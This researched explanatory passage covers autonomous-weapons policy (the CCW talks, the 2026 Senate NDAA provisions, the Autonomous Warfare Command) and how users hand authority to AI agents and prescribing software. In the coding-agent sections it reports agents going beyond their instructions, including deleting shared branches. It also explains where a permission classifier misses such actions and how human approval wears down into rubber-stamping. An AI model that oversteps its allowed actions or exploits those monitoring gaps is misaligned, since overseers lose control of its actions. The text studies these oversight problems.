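Governments agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and have debated them there since. In 2016 they decided to set up a formal group of experts. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

In 2023 the UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, but no binding treaty on these weapons is in force. The expert group was still discussing draft text, including definitions, in 2025, and it was due to report to the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in November 2026. That July, Tan wrote that the talks had made modest progress but not met their main goals, partly because governments disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

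A treaty banning weapons that operate without "meaningful human control" could allow or forbid a wingman that picks among four approved fighters, depending on how its members defined control. Tan argues that countries will find it harder to agree on common rules while their own governments use the terms inconsistently. The Pentagon, for example, has described its own directive incorrectly.

### What Congress proposed in 2026

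American senators tried to put parts of the policy into law in 2026. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

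In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for its version of the 2027 defence authorisation act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Much of its text on autonomous weapons came from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and it also drew on Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Liang reports that it would:

- require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force
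- require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and a fail-safe that allows manual control
- make systems keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
- turn the directive's review process into law
- create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

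The records and the incident database may be the most useful of these. After the Tornado's loss, investigators found that the computer's criteria were too broad, and a database of near misses might reveal such a fault before anyone dies. Requiring a means of intervention would not solve the lost-link problem unless the law also specified what a weapon must do when nobody can reach it.

The bill would not require a human to approve every shot, and NOTUS points out that it does not describe what appropriate human judgment would look like. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 rewrite as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing into law that humans are central to decisions about force. Enforcement would also depend on testing, in which the bill gives the Pentagon's operational testing office a major role. Liang notes that the department's budget request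 would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The committee reported the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on 15 June, and the bill went onto the Senate's calendar. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but it leaves more of the details to the department. Both chambers must agree on one text before it can become law, and Liang called the prospects of the Senate's provisions uncertain.

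### The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command

The Senate committee also backed a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. Combatant commands are the headquarters that direct American forces in operations. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the bill would create the command, but Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that it would only permit the Pentagon to create it.

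On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). A Pentagon memo of 30 November set targets of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for beginning operations (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but the memo's two signatories wrote that without legislation the defense secretary could delegate whatever authority was already available.

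The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly. Vincent's account describes nothing that would change who may approve a shot. Under the 2023 directive, a combatant commander may use an autonomous weapon only in line with its testing, its operators' training and the approval it received, and that rule would also apply to the new command's leader.

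## How authority widens for AI software agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run programs, use websites or send messages. Unlike commanders who use autonomous weapons, people who use AI agents mostly decide for themselves what the agents may do, often with no training. Programmers were the first to use agents in large numbers, so coding provides the best evidence of how people hand authority to them.

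### What a coding agent may do without asking

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault in a website. The agent has to read the code, change some of it, run tests and perhaps put the new version on a shared server. The programmer can share authority over these steps in several ways:

- A permission prompt stops the agent before a command or an edit until the programmer agrees. This is approval before action.
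- A list of pre-approved actions gives standing permission for a class of commands, such as running the tests.
- Automatic approval lets the agent continue without a human answer, either with no check at all or after another program has checked the command.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that automatically approves some of the company's coding agent's actions and checks the rest. The agent may read and search files freely, since neither changes anything. It may also edit files in the project folder, where the programmer can undo mistakes using saved versions. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision. When an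 action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer method, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system turns to the human.

This order is much like the cockpit's. The functions that need no approval are those a person can easily reverse, such as adding and removing map symbols in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate. By contrast, Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination.

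Between those extremes, the classifier has to infer what the user wants, which Auto GCAS never had to do. In one incident Anthropic logged, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches, or separate lines of work, from a shared server. When the company tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, it missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses that engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The Pilot's Associate could make the same kind of mistake when it treated a pilot's turn as acceptance of a route. The sample is small, but Anthropic also tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

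### What experienced users permit

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed study of how much freedom people give agents. It combines complete Claude Code sessions with 998,481 individual tool calls from software that other organisations built on Anthropic's models. Because of privacy rules, the researchers had Claude classify the material instead of reading it themselves.

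| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20 percent, among people with fewer than 50 sessions | More than 40 percent by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5 percent, at around 10 sessions | About 9 percent |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends together to mean that beginners approve each action, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In cockpit terms, users move from approving each action beforehand to giving standing permission with an override as they gain experience.

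The typical turn remained about 45 seconds long, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across new model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

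The study is limited to one company's models, and its strongest findings come from programming, where people can test the results. At the time, Claude Code required manual approval by default, so part of the trend may reflect users changing the settings to suit their taste. The experienced group is also unusual. The comparison included only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching that many sessions.

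The interruption rate is also hard to interpret because it is measured per turn rather than per action. Suppose a beginner's turn contains 10 actions and an experienced user's contains 30. If the beginner interrupts 5 percent of turns and the experienced user 9 percent, the beginner interrupts once per 200 actions and the experienced user about once per 333. The experienced user would therefore interrupt a larger share of turns but a smaller share of actions. The Decoder was similarly cautious about the study, concluding that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

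Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex, from 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest to 67 percent on the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, just as a pilot with eight drones would have to approve plans instead of single actions. Vorwerck (2026) writes in *Running auto mode in production* that human review becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

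Comparable figures from other developers are scarce. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) summarises *Habituation at the Gate*, a study of more than 11,000 reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments fell by 22 percent. The article treats this as rubber-stamping, but better code could also explain both changes. Anthropic's study cites research by Sarkar in which experienced developers were more likely to accept an agent's code. It also cites a survey by Pan and colleagues in which agents in use tended to be simple and supervised by people.

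### When testers approved dangerous commands

By August 2026 Anthropic had stronger evidence that permission prompts were failing. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of them. A careful reviewer would also approve 97 percent if 97 percent of the commands were safe, so Anthropic ran an experiment in which the correct response was to refuse.

A research firm paid 1,053 testers to do a coding job in a test environment. Partway through, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it ran nothing harmful. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They refused the command 13.6 percent of the time, while a classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Only six testers refused a command that the classifier would have allowed, so combining the two would have raised the number of commands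 stopped from 937 to 943. The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The Patriot crews of 2003 also failed to use their right to refuse, but they were short of time and information, while the testers could see the dangerous command. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than programmers protecting their own work. That could explain the low starting rate, but it doesn't easily explain the decline during a session.

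Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Users rejected Claude Code's plans for whole tasks 39 percent of the time. A plan arrives once, before work begins, and concerns goals that the user understands, whereas a command arrives in the middle of other work and may be hard to interpret. People seem to exercise more judgement when they are asked for approval less often, which supports the French engineers' view that approval is useful only if the pilot understands the proposal.

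From 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, unless users or administrators had set another. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. The developer was now widening the agent's authority, and users who wanted to keep approving each step had to opt out. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

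### Dots: email and purchases through connected accounts

OpenAI introduced personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects.

Connecting an account lets an agent act, but doesn't determine which messages or purchases it may decide on. It is unclear which of these actions a Dot must confirm with its user. OpenAI's earlier agents had stricter published rules. Futurism reported that Operator, released in 2025, was supposed to get approval before submitting an order or sending an email. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI trained its successor, ChatGPT agent, to request permission for purchases and other tasks with real-world consequences, and to refuse high-risk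 tasks such as banking. The French developer Mistral sets a broader rule for its Work agent. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* requires consent before the agent creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system.

Such rules work poorly for an agent that acts on its own initiative. If a Dot finds a cheap flight at three in the morning, it can wake its owner, wait and perhaps lose the fare, or buy the ticket under standing permission. Buying is reasonable if the owner has set a price, a destination and dates. OpenAI advised users of ChatGPT agent to connect only the apps a task needs and to avoid requests such as "Check my email and handle everything", which give standing permission with no limits.

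Payments also show that an agent's technical ability doesn't determine when people will use it. OpenAI's Instant Checkout let people buy through ChatGPT, but it made errors and many merchants rejected its fee. OpenAI retired it in March 2026, and as with many cockpit functions, the failure was partly commercial. In June, Fortune (2026) reported a new arrangement with Visa that would let people link their cards to ChatGPT and let its agents initiate purchases.

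### Utah's schedule for reducing review

A pilot program for AI prescribing in Utah has an unusually clear schedule for widening an AI system's authority. The program began on 5 October 2026 with software from Nolla Health that examines photographs of a patient's face and prescribes topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review.

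| Patients | What physicians do | Authority of the software |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy | Proposes |
| Up to the 500th | Review each prescription after the software has issued it | Decides, with full later review |
| After that | Check a weekly sample | Decides, with occasional audits |

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* gives a slightly different account of the second stage, saying it covers about 500 more patients. In both accounts, the main transfer of authority comes after the 100th patient, because review from then on can correct a prescription but can't stop it. Acne cream suits this arrangement better than most medicines would. Patients check in every week, and a human clinician takes over if they don't improve or need a medicine that isn't topical, so one patient's treatment can return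 to human control while the pilot continues.

KSL's account gives patient numbers for each stage but no error rate that would return the whole pilot to an earlier stage and restore full approval. Any such trigger would belong in the safety protocol attached to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The agreement lasts 12 months, and all parties, including the company, must sign any change to the protocol. If the law changes and the parties can't agree on an amendment, the agreement ends.

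Utah does expect performance to matter. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief Process* provides for monthly meetings on whether an agreement needs adjusting. It also calls for public reports on the benchmark results that allowed each new phase, and on how often physicians disagree with the software compared with how often they disagree with each other.

Another Utah pilot, in which Legion's software renews some psychiatric prescriptions, has explicit thresholds. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that clinicians must agree with the software in more than 98 percent of the first 250 cases. Five disagreements would keep it in the first stage. Clinicians review the next 1,000 cases afterwards, and agreement must reach 99 percent before the pilot moves to sampling. An older renewal pilot, run by the company Doctronic,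 was still in its first phase in April 2026, and a physician was approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026).

If physicians found no serious errors among a hundred patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent. With no serious errors among five hundred patients, that limit would fall to about 0.6 percent. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but such cases don't include everything that happens when real patients photograph themselves and use the medicine.

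Agreement between physician and software is also an imperfect measure of safety. A physician who has approved dozens of sound recommendations may begin to accept them from habit. The agreement rate would then rise even if the recommendations had not improved, and in a pilot like Legion's, that rise could help justify less review and more authority for the agent.

Nolla's software has the authority to issue prescriptions that no physician has seen, but the company remains answerable for them because it may not use its terms of service to exclude liability for harm caused by the software's output. In the cockpit, the pilot who gave the software permission usually also answered for the result.

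### Levels defined by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by what is left for the user to do. Its five levels have rough equivalents in the cockpit.

| User's role | What the agent does | Nearest cockpit arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Acts on the user's commands | An autopilot that holds a height the pilot has set |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works with the user, who can take over at any point | The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, as its designers intended it |
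| 3. Consultant | Leads the work, and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | Have Raider II, loosely, since it planned an attack from an operator's priorities |
| 4. Approver | Asks only when it fails or reaches a specified risk | A CCA that flies itself but needs approval to fire |
| 5. Observer | Acts alone while the user monitors | Auto GCAS during a recovery |

At level 4, the user may specify in advance when the agent must ask, much as British pilots set the Cognitive Cockpit's authority before take-off. The framework leaves open how to prevent "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" at this level, a problem Anthropic's testers later demonstrated.

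Focusing on the user's role helps separate autonomy from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adopts this distinction and concludes that developers should measure how much user involvement an agent requests, in addition to testing its capability. The history of weapons release supports that conclusion.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels to set how strictly an organisation should govern an agent. But a single level describes a whole agent poorly, as it does a whole aircraft, because the user's role can change from one action to the next. In auto mode, a Claude Code user is an observer when the agent reads a file and may become an approver when the classifier blocks a command.

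### How far the cockpit comparison holds

The cockpit pattern predicts fairly well which actions developers delegate to software agents first. Reading files and making edits that can be undone resemble changing a display or pointing a sensor, while deleting shared data is closer to releasing a weapon. But many users don't follow the developers' order. In the August data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, which delegated trivial and destructive actions at the same time.

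Scope is the largest difference. Permission to release chaff covers one action with a familiar purpose. Allowing an agent to run any Python program grants more than it seems to, because such a program can delete files, send data or change a server, and the programmer can't foresee everything the rule might permit. Anthropic found that 43 percent of active command-line users had written rules of this kind, and another 5 percent allowed any shell command. Auto mode sets such rules aside because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

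Aircraft functions change more slowly than AI models. After long flight tests, squadron pilots relied on much the same Auto GCAS for years. Anthropic's February study discusses Claude Opus 4.5, and the company's August article refers to Claude Opus 5. Six months of good experience with one model is only indirect evidence about its replacement, but a rule the user wrote for the old model may still apply to the new one.

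Pilots in the American helicopter trial had to train on the associate first, but anyone with a subscription can start a coding agent without training. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, partly to find out whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent successfully.

Other differences favour agents. Developers can test them cheaply on thousands of commands, and most of their mistakes do less harm than a crash. Claude judged only 0.8 percent of the tool calls in the February study irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. The cockpit record is therefore better evidence of the order in which people hand over decisions than of whether it is safe to do so.

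### Justified trust or approval fatigue

People may give an agent wider permission because they have learned what it does well. More frequent interruptions and the many rejected plans support this reading, because both suggest that users are still paying attention. The results from Anthropic's staff also fit, since success rose as interventions fell. On this view, users stop approving every command as they gain experience and focus on what matters.

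The other explanation is that people stop checking because they get too many prompts. The testers' falling refusal rate is the best evidence for this, and the broad allow-rules suggest that many users care more about avoiding interruptions than about setting precise limits. Both explanations could apply to the same person, who might study a plan carefully and then approve 60 commands without reading them.

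Automatic approval rates can't separate these explanations, and they became even less informative after Anthropic changed the default. More useful data would include:

| What to measure | If trust is justified | If users are fatigued |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless imitations of dangerous commands, placed in the projects of users who agreed to take part | Experienced users refuse at least as many as beginners | Refusals fall with experience |
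| Time spent on each prompt | Users spend longer on riskier commands | Users answer all prompts at about the same speed |
| Permissions after an error or a change of model | Users narrow them until the agent has a new record | Users leave them unchanged |
| Serious harm per 1,000 actions on similar tasks | It stays level or falls as permissions widen | It rises as permissions widen |

The first measurement would extend Anthropic's experiment from paid testers to people whose own work is at risk, and from one session to months of use. Utah could apply the same idea by having some physicians record a decision before seeing the software's recommendation. If those physicians disagreed with the software much more often than physicians who saw its answer first, habit would partly explain the high agreement rates.
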